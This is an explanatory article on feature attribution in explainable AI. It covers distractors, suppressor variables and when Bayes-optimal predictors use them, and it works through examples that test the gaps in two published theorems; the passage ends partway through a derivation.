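# Feature Attributions, Distractor Features and Bayes-Optimal Predictors

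## What are feature attributions, distractors and Bayes-optimal predictors?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output. A feature is one part of the model's input, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a document or the age in a patient's record, and an attribution scores each feature by how much it matters to the output. These techniques belong to the field of explainable artificial intelligence, and people use them when a model is too complex to understand directly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist looking at an automated diagnosis. If tissue that looks cancerous to her has high scores, she has some reason to trust the diagnosis, but if the high scores are on features with no known connection to cancer, she might dismiss the model. The paper also separates global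 methods, which give a feature one score for the whole model, from local methods, which give it a new score for each input.

Feature attribution methods often give high scores to features that by themselves carry no information about what the model predicts. Such features are usually called distractors. A high score on a distractor is not always a mistake, because the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is the best predictor that the data allow, ignores some distractors but must use others. Working out whether an attribution is wrong, and why, therefore takes some care.

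### How attribution methods score a feature

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as cow and camel. The true class of an input is its label. Most neural-network classifiers output a probability for each class. They first compute a raw score S_c for each class c, then apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k. For example, raw scores of 2 for camel and 0 for cow become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

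The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important that pixel is. It then approximates a deep network by a linear model around one image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, and their absolute values form a saliency map.

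A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is higher than at x = 0. They propose integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input (such as a black image) to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. With a baseline of x = 0, the average gradient in the example is 1/2 and x changes by 2, so x gets a score of 1, the full change in output. The scores of all features always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

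Erasure methods remove part of the input and record how the model's output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and tracked the probability of the correct class, a procedure called occlusion. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable class.

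*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which deletes many random subsets of words or image patches, runs the classifier on each altered input, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the inputs closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Applied to a classifier, the method adds features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Most classifiers cannot accept an input with missing features, so the output for a partial input has to be defined separately. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it as the expected output given the features already present,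 and often approximate it by treating the features as independent.

Removal is more common than this list suggests. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 methods that simulate removing features, including LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values). Each of these methods needs a rule for representing a removed feature, and integrated gradients needs a baseline. These choices can completely change the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the model f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Neither result is an error, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

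### The Bayes-optimal predictor

To judge whether a score is reasonable it helps to know what a perfect classifier would do with the same data. Take two classes, with Y = 1 for camel and Y = 0 for cow. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the function

f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the true probability that an input x shows a camel, given everything in x. Anyone who answers "camel" for that input is wrong with probability 1 − f*(x), and anyone who answers "cow" is wrong with probability f*(x). Choosing the likelier class at every input therefore gives the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. That rate need not be zero, because some inputs may be ambiguous.

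Bayes' rule builds this function out of simpler parts. Write p(x | Y = 1) for the density of camel pictures, which describes how likely each picture x is among pictures of camels, and p(x | Y = 0) for the density of cow pictures. These are the class-conditional densities. With π for the overall share of camels,

f*(x) = π p(x | Y = 1) / [π p(x | Y = 1) + (1 − π) p(x | Y = 0)].

The numerator measures how often x occurs as a camel, and the denominator measures how often x occurs at all. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the formula without π, which is correct when all classes are equally common.

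In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in a set with equally many of each. Given only that a picture has a watermark, the probability that it shows a dog is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If dogs had made up only a tenth of the set, the same calculation would give about 0.31.

Nobody knows the class-conditional densities for ordinary photographs, so f* is an ideal that a well-trained classifier may approach. Researchers choose the densities in artificial problems and can write f* down exactly, which is why so much of the theory uses toy examples with two features.

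The formula is undefined outside the support of the data, which is the set of inputs that can occur. Both class-conditional densities are zero there, so the fraction becomes 0/0 and the Bayes-optimal predictor has no value. Srinivas and colleagues make this point about images, which fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrays. A neural network still returns probabilities for any array, including a photograph with a grey square in the middle. Two networks that agree on every input in the support are therefore equally optimal, however much they differ elsewhere.

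### Marginal and conditional association

A feature has a marginal association with the label if knowing its value alone changes the probabilities of the labels. It has a conditional association if knowing its value changes those probabilities when other features are already known. A feature can have either kind of association without the other.

A small example, adapted from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, shows how. The label y is +1 or −1, with equal chances. A separate fair coin decides a noise term η, also +1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus the noise, and the second feature is the noise alone. Four cases are possible, each with probability 1/4:

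| Label y | Noise η | x₁ = y + η | x₂ = η |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The second feature, x₂, is +1 in half of the cases for either label, so it has no marginal association with y, and a guess based on x₂ alone is right half the time. The best guess from x₁ alone is right 75% of the time, because values of 2 and −2 determine the label but a value of 0 does not. In the two cases where x₁ = 0, y is +1 when x₂ = −1 and −1 when x₂ = +1. So x₂ has a conditional association with y given x₁, and the two features together always determine the label.

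Conversely, a third feature that was an exact copy of x₁ would have a marginal association with the label, but no association once x₁ was known.

The same table shows the support, which is the set of four pairs of values that can occur. An erasure method that replaced x₂ with its average, 0, would give the classifier pairs such as (2, 0), for which f* is undefined.

### Distractors and spurious features

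A distractor is a feature, or a group of features, whose distribution is the same for every label. In the table, x₂ is a distractor. A group is a distractor only if its joint distribution is the same for every label. For example, if the label records whether two fair coins match, each coin alone is a distractor, but the pair is not.

Formal definitions of a distractor vary. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image with a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which pixels to keep. They require the discarded part to be independent of the label and the mask to keep as few pixels as possible, which agrees with the definition above. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) also requires the kept part alone to give the same label probabilities as the full image. Under that definition, x₂ is not a distractor, because discarding it loses information.

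"Distractor" has other meanings too. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) treats the input as a sum of signal and distractor, so the distractor is the noise itself, which can be part of an informative feature, as η is part of x₁. In *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), a "contextual distractor" is a feature whose presence lowers the model's output for a chosen class. This definition concerns the model's behaviour, and such a feature may be highly informative about the label.

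Distractors are easy to confuse with spurious features, but spurious features predict the label. Suppose that in a dataset of cow and camel photographs, most of the camels stand on sand. Someone who wanted a classifier to recognise camels would prefer that it not depend on sand, which is not part of a camel. But sand predicts the label in this dataset, so it is not a distractor, and Bhalla and colleagues count it as part of the signal. An optimal predictor may use it. If the animal is so blurred that cow and camel are equally likely, and sand appears in nine of ten camel pictures and one of ten cow pictures, the sand raises the probability of a camel from 0.5 to 0.9. If the animal is clear enough to identify with certainty, the sand adds no information.

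Real datasets contain many such features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The word "Posting", a leftover of the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. LIME correctly highlighted "Posting", because the word predicted the label in the newsgroups, although it did not elsewhere. A Bayes-optimal predictor is optimal for one distribution of data and may perform poorly when the distribution changes.

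Whether part of an image is a distractor also depends on the dataset. In one version of Clark and colleagues' data, a watermark appears on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, which makes it a spurious feature. In a second version, the same watermark appears on half of the pictures in each class, so it is a distractor.

### The puzzle

If skies look the same, on average, above cows and above camels, an attribution for the photograph of a camel on sand might still give the sky a high score, though one would expect it to pick out the hump and perhaps the sand. Bhalla and colleagues use this example to explain why such a result is strange. A feature with no information about the label cannot help to predict it, so an attribution should not count it as important, yet attributions often highlight such features. Clark and colleagues found this pattern with all five attribution methods they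 tried. The watermarked area received a higher share of the importance whether or not the watermark predicted the label.

The argument has a weak step because a feature that carries no information alone can still help in combination with others, as the table above shows. A high score for the sky therefore has three possible explanations. First, the data may make the sky useful. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather as possible suppressors, which are distractors that become informative once other features are known. Second, the trained classifier may not be optimal, and its output may depend on the sky when an optimal predictor would ignore it. Third, the attribution method may test the classifier on inputs that never occur, such as a camel under a flat grey rectangle, and base the sky's score on the classifier's response to them.

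These are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. Sundararajan and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried to evaluate attribution methods by experiment. They could not think of a test that separated artefacts of the altered inputs from faults of the model and faults of the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead. These three problems do not include a distractor that the data make useful, which even a perfect classifier would depend on.

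## When does a Bayes-optimal predictor use a distractor?

A Bayes-optimal predictor uses a distractor when the distractor changes the probability of the label given everything else in the input. To make this exact, split the features into a group D and the remaining features R. The predictor f* ignores D if its output depends on R alone, which means that

P(Y = 1 | R, D) = P(Y = 1 | R)

for every input that can occur. With two labels, this is the definition of conditional independence. So f* ignores a group of features exactly when the label is independent of that group given the remaining features.

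The definition of a distractor does not mention R, so knowing that a feature is a distractor does not settle whether f* uses it.

The criterion applies to the group as a whole. If a dataset contains two copies of an informative measurement, f* can ignore either one but not both.

Many users want only the likelier label, and a feature can change a label's probability without changing which label is likelier. Suppose that a blood test gives the right answer 95% of the time on fresh samples and 65% of the time on old ones, that both labels are equally common, and that half the samples are old whatever the label. The age of the sample is a distractor. The best decision is always to follow the test, so the accuracy is 80% with or without the sample's age. But f* uses the age, because the probability that the test is right depends on it. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation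 rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, point out that if the label is independent of a feature given the rest, removing the feature changes neither the best decision nor the lowest possible error rate. The converse is false, since removing the sample's age changes neither of these even though the label depends on the age given the test result.

### Four kinds of feature

Marginal and conditional association together sort features into four kinds:

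| | Adds information given the other features | Adds nothing given the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label alone | Ordinary signal: f* uses it | Redundant proxy: f* ignores it |
| Does not predict the label alone | Suppressor: f* uses it | Irrelevant distractor: f* ignores it |

Weichwald and colleagues use the same division to interpret brain recordings. Neuroscientists fit encoding models, which predict brain activity from the experimental condition, and decoding models, which predict the condition from brain activity. They usually test each feature in an encoding model separately, which detects marginal association, whereas a feature matters in a decoding model only if it improves the prediction when the other features are present.

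An experiment by Weichwald and colleagues includes some redundant proxies. Eighteen men either rested or planned a reaching movement while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain rhythms. By comparing encoding and decoding models, Weichwald and colleagues concluded that the instruction affected rhythms in areas such as the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex only through other brain processes. Those rhythms depended on the instruction, but they did not improve a decoder that already had the other features.

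A feature's place in the table depends on which other features the dataset contains. Suppose one sensor records the noise in an informative measurement, and a second sensor records the same noise plus random errors of its own. The first sensor is then a suppressor and the second is an irrelevant distractor, but removing the first makes the second a suppressor.

### Cancelling noise exactly

The simplest suppressor is a sensor that records only noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two recording channels. The first records the brain's response to an experimental condition along with a much stronger distractor, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the heartbeat. As in the earlier coin-flip example, x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, where z is the label, +1 or −1, and the noise d is now the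 heartbeat. The best linear classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which equals z however strong the heartbeat is. Its weights are 1 and −1, equal in size, even though the second channel contains no information about the condition.

The suppressor's weight can also be much larger than the signal feature's. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) lets the signal and the distractor enter the features at different strengths. If x₁ = a₁z + d₁ρ and x₂ = d₂ρ, where z is the signal and ρ is the distractor, the weights that recover z are 1/a₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂), so the second is d₁/d₂ times the size of the first. If the second channel picks up the heartbeat at a fifth of the first channel's strength, it needs a weight five times as large, because the classifier must scale the heartbeat up before subtracting it.

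Suppressors do not have to come from a separate sensor. Haufe and colleagues also consider a classifier that decides whether a stimulus has occurred, using brain activity from before and after the moment it may have occurred. The earlier activity carries no information about the stimulus, but it provides a baseline for measuring the change. In a medical example from Wilming, Budding and colleagues, a blood marker has a different baseline in men and women. The disease is equally common in both, so sex alone does not predict it, but a model can diagnose more accurately by using sex to subtract the right baseline.

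### Cancelling noise partly

Two sensors rarely record exactly the same noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues therefore analyse a model in which the noise in one feature only partly predicts the noise in the other:

x₁ = z + η₁
x₂ = η₂

The label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are jointly Gaussian and independent of z, with mean zero, variances s₁² and s₂², and correlation c. The first feature is centred at 1 for one label and −1 for the other. The second has the same distribution for both labels, so it is a distractor.

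Bayes' rule gives f*. Since the labels are equally common, the log odds log[f*/(1 − f*)] are the difference between the logarithms of the two class-conditional densities. The densities are Gaussians of the same shape with centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The quadratic terms in x are the same in both and cancel, which leaves a linear function:

log[f*/(1 − f*)] = 2(x₁ − k x₂) / [s₁²(1 − c²)], where k = c·s₁/s₂.

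Given x₂, the best estimate of the noise in x₁ is k x₂, and f* subtracts this estimate from x₁. The remaining noise has variance s₁²(1 − c²), which is smaller than s₁² whenever c is not zero. f* then divides by this variance, so it is more confident when less noise remains. The weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂), and dividing this vector by √(1 + k²) gives it unit length.

If c = 0, x₂ has zero weight and is an irrelevant distractor. For any other c, x₂ is a suppressor, and its weight has the opposite sign to the correlation.

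With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, k is about 1.012 and the unit-length weights are about (0.703, −0.711), so the distractor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. The combination x₁ − k x₂ equals z plus Gaussian noise, and the best decision is the sign of this combination. It is correct with probability Φ(1/√v), where v is the noise variance and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With x₁ alone, v = 0.8 and the accuracy is about 86.8%. With both features, v = 0.8 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.288 and the accuracy is about 96.9%. Adding x₂ therefore removes about three quarters of the errors, although the accuracy with x₂ alone is 50%.

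The effect on a single prediction can be even larger. Here is the probability that z = +1 when x₁ = 0.5, for several values of x₂:

| x₂ | Probability that z = +1 |
|---|---|
| unknown | 0.777 |
| −0.5 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.970 |
| 0.5 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.028 |

When x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the noise has probably pushed x₁ down by about 0.5. Without the noise, x₁ would have been about 1, the centre for z = +1. If x₂ = 1 instead, the noise has probably pushed x₁ up by about 1. Without the noise, x₁ would have been about −0.5, so −1 is the better guess for z. If x₂ = 0, x₁ needs no correction, but large noise in x₁ is less likely than it was when x₂ was unknown, so x₁ = 0.5 is stronger evidence for z = +1.

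These differences average out. For every value of x₂, the average output of f* over the inputs with that value is 0.5. A similar result holds for any distractor, because averaging f* over the inputs that share its value gives the probability of the label given that value, which for a distractor is the overall share π. A plot of the predictor's output against x₂ would show no trend, although changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the output a great deal.

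A suppressor's weight is a poor measure of how much the suppressor helps. Accuracy depends on s₁ and c but not on s₂, so recording x₂ in different units changes its weight without changing any prediction. In a Gaussian example from Haufe and colleagues, the distractor gets twice the weight of the informative channel. Adding it raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92, a useful gain but smaller than the weights might suggest. They explain that a classifier's weights must both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and a single weight does not show how much of it serves each purpose.

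Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues do not expect suppressors in real data to be perfectly uncorrelated with the label, so they also consider a second feature with some signal, x₂ = εz + η₂. (Their appendix gives x₂ a mean of ε for both labels, but the equation implies means of ε and −ε, which are used here.) The weight on x₂ is then proportional to ε·s₁ − c·s₂, and the model covers all four cases in the earlier table. With ε = 0, x₂ is a suppressor or an irrelevant distractor, depending on c. With ε = c·s₂/s₁, about 0.632 for the numbers above, x₂ equals 0.632·x₁ plus independent noise. It is then a redundant proxy, because f* ignores it even though it predicts the label with about 81% accuracy by itself. For other non-zero values of ε, x₂ is an ordinary signal.

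A feature's weight can still have the opposite sign to its correlation with the label. At ε = 0.3, x₂ tends to be higher when z = +1, and guessing the label from the sign of x₂ is right about 66% of the time. Yet f* gives x₂ a negative weight, because x₂ is more useful for estimating the noise in x₁ than as direct evidence about the label.

### Why the other features make a distractor informative

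Causal diagrams give a general account of how a feature can be independent of the label and still help to predict it. In such a diagram an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the heartbeat example, the label and the heartbeat both influence the first channel:

label → x₁ ← x₂

A variable with two incoming arrows, like x₁, is a collider. Its two causes may be independent, but they become dependent once the collider's value is known, because each could explain that value.

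Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading follows the simplified equation

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has no connection with who has the disease. Now take a reading of 140. If the breakfast is unknown, the probability of diabetes is about 0.61. After an average breakfast it is about 0.93, because the meal does not account for so high a reading. After a breakfast with 100 units of carbohydrate it is only about 0.02. The large breakfast does not protect anyone from diabetes, but it explains the glucose.

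Knowing x₁ creates an association between x₂ and the label at a collider, but removes one in a chain or a fork. In both the chain label → x₁ → x₂ and the fork label ← x₁ → x₂, the feature x₂ predicts the label on its own but adds nothing once x₁ is known, so it is a redundant proxy.

A suppressor x₂ can be useful without causing the informative feature x₁. A hidden source of noise H could affect both, as in label → x₁ ← H → x₂, and x₂ would help because it carries information about H. Weichwald and colleagues give the example x₂ → x₁ ← H → label for features that come before the label, as brain activity comes before a movement. Here H is unobserved brain activity that affects both x₁ and the movement, and x₂ helps to separate the part of x₁ that comes from H from the rest.

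The label's Markov blanket is the smallest set of features that makes the label independent of all the others. Exact duplicates can allow more than one such set. The optimal predictor f* needs the features in the blanket and can ignore the rest. In a typical causal diagram without hidden variables, the blanket consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Breakfast is in the last group. A person who looked only for causes and effects of diabetes would leave breakfast out and make worse predictions.

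### Suppressors before machine learning

The term "suppressor variable" is much older than feature attribution. Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, trace it to Horst, who used it in 1941 for a predictor that is uncorrelated with the outcome but correlated with another predictor, and that increases the share of the outcome's variance the regression explains. Horst expected ordinary predictors generally to have positive weights and suppressors to have negative ones. The heartbeat channel fits this description.

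Later definitions were broader. In *A Revised Definition for Suppressor Variables* (1974), Conger counted a variable as a suppressor if including it raised the regression weight of another predictor, even if the variable was correlated with the outcome. Friedman and Wall tried to unify the competing definitions for regressions with two predictors. They held each predictor's correlation with the outcome fixed and varied the correlation between the predictors. According to *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022), each region of the resulting graphs matches a case that earlier researchers had defined.

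The algebra shows why one graph can fit several definitions of suppression. With standardized predictors, the weight on the second is proportional to r₂ − r₁·r₁₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Horst's suppressor is the case r₂ = 0. If r₁ and r₂ are both positive, the weight falls as r₁₂ rises, reaches zero when r₁₂ = r₂/r₁, and is negative beyond that. *Suppression situations in multiple linear regression* (Shieh, 2006) compared the two most common definitions and found that neither kind of suppression fully matches a significant partial F test, a standard test of whether an added predictor improves a regression. Selecting predictors by that test is therefore not a reliable way to identify suppressors.

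Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues raised the problem for the classifiers that neuroscientists use to decode brain recordings. They warned that a surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place. Other researchers had called distractors confounds. Weichwald and colleagues rejected that name because it suggests that the features only interfere, and preferred to say that a feature "provides brain state context". They cite an earlier analysis that used this kind of feature to infer that gamma oscillations influence another brain rhythm, assuming that no relevant cause was missing.

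Definitions of a suppressor still differ. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues describe it broadly as a variable that is uninformative itself but statistically related to an informative one. That would include the second, less precise noise sensor, even when f* ignores it. Martin and Haufe instead count any feature, informative or not, that is connected to the label by a path containing a collider. The feature with ε = 0.3 is not a suppressor under Horst's definition, because it is correlated with the label, and the table of four cases lists it as an ordinary signal. It is a suppressor under Conger's definition, because including it raises the weight on x₁, and under Martin and Haufe's, because x₁ is a collider between it and the label.

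## Do attributions of a Bayes-optimal predictor leave distractors out?

According to two theorems from 2023, attributions of a Bayes-optimal predictor do leave distractors out. Srinivas and colleagues' theorem covers input gradients, and Bhalla and colleagues' covers erasure. Both seem to conflict with the Gaussian example above, where f* gives a distractor slightly more weight than the informative feature. Much of the conflict arises because the theorems define "distractor" differently, but both proofs also have gaps. The counterexamples below are small enough to check by hand.

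### The signal-manifold theorem

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to explain why the input gradients of some neural networks, mainly those trained to resist small changes to their input, look like the object in the picture. They proposed that such networks resemble the Bayes-optimal predictor, so they set out to show that its gradients highlight only the informative part of an image.

They divide each image x with a mask m. Write x⊙m for the image with the kept features intact and the rest set to zero, and x⊙(1−m) for the reverse. The discarded part must have the same distribution for every label:

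p(x⊙(1−m) | y) = p(x⊙(1−m)).

Of all the masks that satisfy this, they take the one that keeps the fewest features on average. The features it keeps are the signal, and the rest are the distractor. The mask can differ between images because the animal is not always in the same place.

They also assume that images lie on a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel arrays. Its tangent directions are the small changes that keep an image on the surface. The signal manifold is the part that remains after masking out the distractor. The theorem states that the input gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. In the proof, this means the gradient is zero on every feature the mask discards. A gradient map of such a classifier would then never highlight a distractor, even a suppressor.

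Since f* is undefined outside the support, the proof begins by adding random noise to the data so that the densities are positive everywhere. It then proceeds in three steps.

It begins with Bayes' rule, which gives

∇ log p(y=i | x) = ∇ log p(x | y=i) − Σⱼ p(y=j | x) ∇ log p(x | y=j).

The first term is the direction in which x becomes more typical of class i. The second is the average of these directions over all classes, weighted by the probability of each class given x. This step is correct even if the classes are not equally common.

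The next step in the proof is the claim that each class-conditional gradient is tangent to the data manifold, so any weighted sum of them is too. The claim is trivially true if the data fill the whole space, but it can fail otherwise. In the heartbeat example, x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, so the data lie on two parallel lines, one for each label, in the direction (1, 1). If d has variance 1 and we add independent noise of variance 0.01 to each feature, the gradient of the log odds is about (100.5, −99.5), almost at a right angle to the lines. The shortest way to change the label is to cross from one line to the other, and moving along a line hardly affects it.

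The last step of the proof concerns only the gradient on the discarded features. This part of each class-conditional gradient is written as d(x), the same for every class. The result is d(x) − Σⱼ p(y=j | x) d(x), which is zero because the probabilities add up to one. The reason given for using the same d(x) is that the distractor is independent of the label. But d(x) comes from the density of the whole image, and the definition restricts only the density of the discarded features alone.

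### Where the cancellation fails

Suppose for simplicity that one mask applies to all inputs, and write s for the kept features and d for the discarded ones. Then

log p(s, d | y) = log p(d | y) + log p(s | d, y).

By definition, the first term on the right is the same for every label, so its derivative does cancel. The second term describes how the signal varies with the distractor within a class, and the definition does not restrict it. What remains of the gradient is

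∇_d log p(y=i | x) = ∇_d log p(s | d, y=i) − Σⱼ p(y=j | x) ∇_d log p(s | d, y=j).

This is zero for every label only if ∇_d log p(s | d, y) is the same for every class, because each class's derivative must equal their average. The ratio of p(s | d, y=i) to p(s | d, y=j) then does not change with d, and neither do the label probabilities. So the cancellation requires the label to be independent of the distractor given the signal, although a zero gradient guarantees this only between values of d connected by a continuous path within the support. Marginal independence of the label and the distractor is not enough, as the previous section showed.

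The two-feature Gaussian example of Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues satisfies the definition but contradicts the theorem. With the same numbers as before (s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8), x₂ is independent of the label and x₁ is not, so the sparsest mask keeps x₁ and discards x₂. At the input (0.5, 0.5), if z = +1, the noise in x₁ is −0.5 and x₂ should be around −0.32. If z = −1, the noise in x₁ is 1.5 and x₂ should be around 0.95. The actual value of x₂ lies between these two, so the derivatives of log p(x | z) with respect to x₂ have opposite signs (−4.53 for z = +1 and 2.49 for z = −1), whereas the proof requires them to be equal. The gradient of log f* at this input is about (3.54, −3.59), so a gradient map would score the distractor slightly above the signal.

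The theorem still fails here if the mask can vary from input to input. A mask cannot discard both features on any set of inputs with positive probability, because the two class-conditional densities are equal only on the decision boundary. Suppose it discarded x₁ instead of x₂ on some set C. Let h(x) be the density for z = +1 minus the density for z = −1. For the discarded parts to have the same distribution under both labels, h would have to integrate to zero within C along every line of constant x₁ and every line of constant x₂. The integral of (x₁ − k x₂)·h(x) over C would then be zero. But h has the same sign as x₁ − k x₂, so this integral can be zero only if C has zero area.

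The theorem can also be stated in terms of robustness. Srinivas and colleagues prove separately that, for very small random noise, a model's gradient lies on a manifold exactly when noise perpendicular to that manifold has no effect on the model's output. This equivalence does not involve labels or distractors, so the gap does not affect it. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024), which adapts integrated gradients to the data manifold, builds on this geometric part of their work. If the gradient of f* lay on the signal manifold, the equivalence would make f* insensitive to small noise in the distractor. In the Gaussian example, however, when both features receive equal amounts of small noise, the noise in x₂ causes about 51% of the mean squared change in the output.

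Optimal classifiers can also lack other kinds of robustness. Richardson and Weiss (2020) built realistic image datasets for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier. When the data had certain asymmetries, tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make even this classifier misclassify it.

The definition gives a stranger result for the earlier example, where the label records whether two fair coins match. The sparsest mask keeps one coin and discards the other. Keeping either coin is equally sparse, although the proof takes it as obvious that there is only one distractor distribution. The "signal" is then a single coin, which gives no information about the label by itself, even though f* needs both coins equally.

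### When the theorem does hold

The theorem holds if the distractor adds no information about the label once the signal is known. Srinivas and colleagues seem to have had such cases in mind. They introduce the definition with pictures of cats and dogs, where the label is independent of the background and also depends "purely on the object". The second condition supplies the conditional independence that the theorem needs, but it is not in the formal definition.

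The signal and the distractor can be related. Suppose r is 1 or 2 with equal probability, x₂ = r, and x₁ is r for one label and −r for the other. Then |x₁| = x₂, but the sign of x₁ gives the label, so f* can ignore x₂. Similarly, evening light might darken both an animal and the sky behind it without making the sky useful for identifying the animal, as long as the animal is still easy to recognise.

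If the animal is hard to recognise, the same relation can make the background useful. Clark and colleagues point out that a watermark with no information about the label could act as a suppressor, because a model could compare informative and uninformative pixels under the watermark and subtract it. If the watermark's strength varied from picture to picture, the model could use the uninformative pixels to estimate how much to subtract. Those pixels would be distractors under the definition, and f* would have a non-zero gradient with respect to them.

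Srinivas and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that an optimal classifier does not need to model the distractor because the signal is sufficient. A lemma in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) addresses the case where the signal is not sufficient. It applies to loss functions that reward accurate probabilities, such as log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Under these losses, a predictor that outputs p(y | s) has a higher expected loss than one that outputs p(y | x) whenever the two differ, and neither a larger model nor more data removes the gap. At the Gaussian input (0.5, 1), the probability of z = +1 is 0.777 based on the first feature alone and 0.028 under f*. Predicting 0.777 there raises the expected log loss by about 1.34.

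Srinivas and colleagues also tested trained networks on handwritten digits, with the letter "A" placed at random above or below each digit. Noise on the letter affected the networks less than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a network trained to be robust. This fits the theorem, but the letter is not a suppressor, because it is always the same and the digit is enough to identify the label. The experiment therefore could not reveal the problem.

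### The remark about linear models

Srinivas and colleagues make a similar claim about linear models trained to minimise squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on the weights. If a feature xᵢ is uncorrelated with the label, they argue, then wᵢxᵢ is uncorrelated with it too, so the only way to minimise the squared error is to set wᵢ = 0. For two features with mean zero, the squared error is

E(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − z)² = w₁²E[x₁²] + 2w₁w₂E[x₁x₂] + w₂²E[x₂²] − 2w₁E[x₁z] − 2w₂E[x₂z] + E[z²].

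If x₂ is uncorrelated with the label, the term with E[x₂z] disappears, but the term with E[x₁x₂] remains, and a suitable w₂ can make it negative. Without the penalty, the best w₂ is −w₁E[x₁x₂]/E[x₂²], which is zero only if the two features are uncorrelated or the model does not use x₁. The argument leaves out the possibility that w₂x₂ is uncorrelated with the label but correlated with the error in w₁x₁.

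In the Gaussian example, the best weights are about 0.776 and −0.786, with a mean squared error of 0.224. Fixing w₂ at zero raises the lowest possible error to 0.444. The penalty only adds λ to the denominator, giving w₂ = −w₁E[x₁x₂]/(E[x₂²] + λ), so a larger λ shrinks the distractor's weight relative to w₁ but never makes it zero. The remark is correct if the features are uncorrelated with one another.

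### Ignoring a component while using a feature

In one sense, f* does ignore the distractor, even in the Gaussian example. Srinivas and colleagues mention that one could define signals and distractors with linear projections instead of masks, but they leave this for later work. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) had already used the words in a similar way, treating an input as the sum of a signal and a distractor and describing how a network's weights cancel the distractor.

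Let t = x₁ − k x₂, the combination that f* uses. Every input in the Gaussian example is then the sum of two parts:

(x₁, x₂) = t·(1, 0) + x₂·(k, 1).

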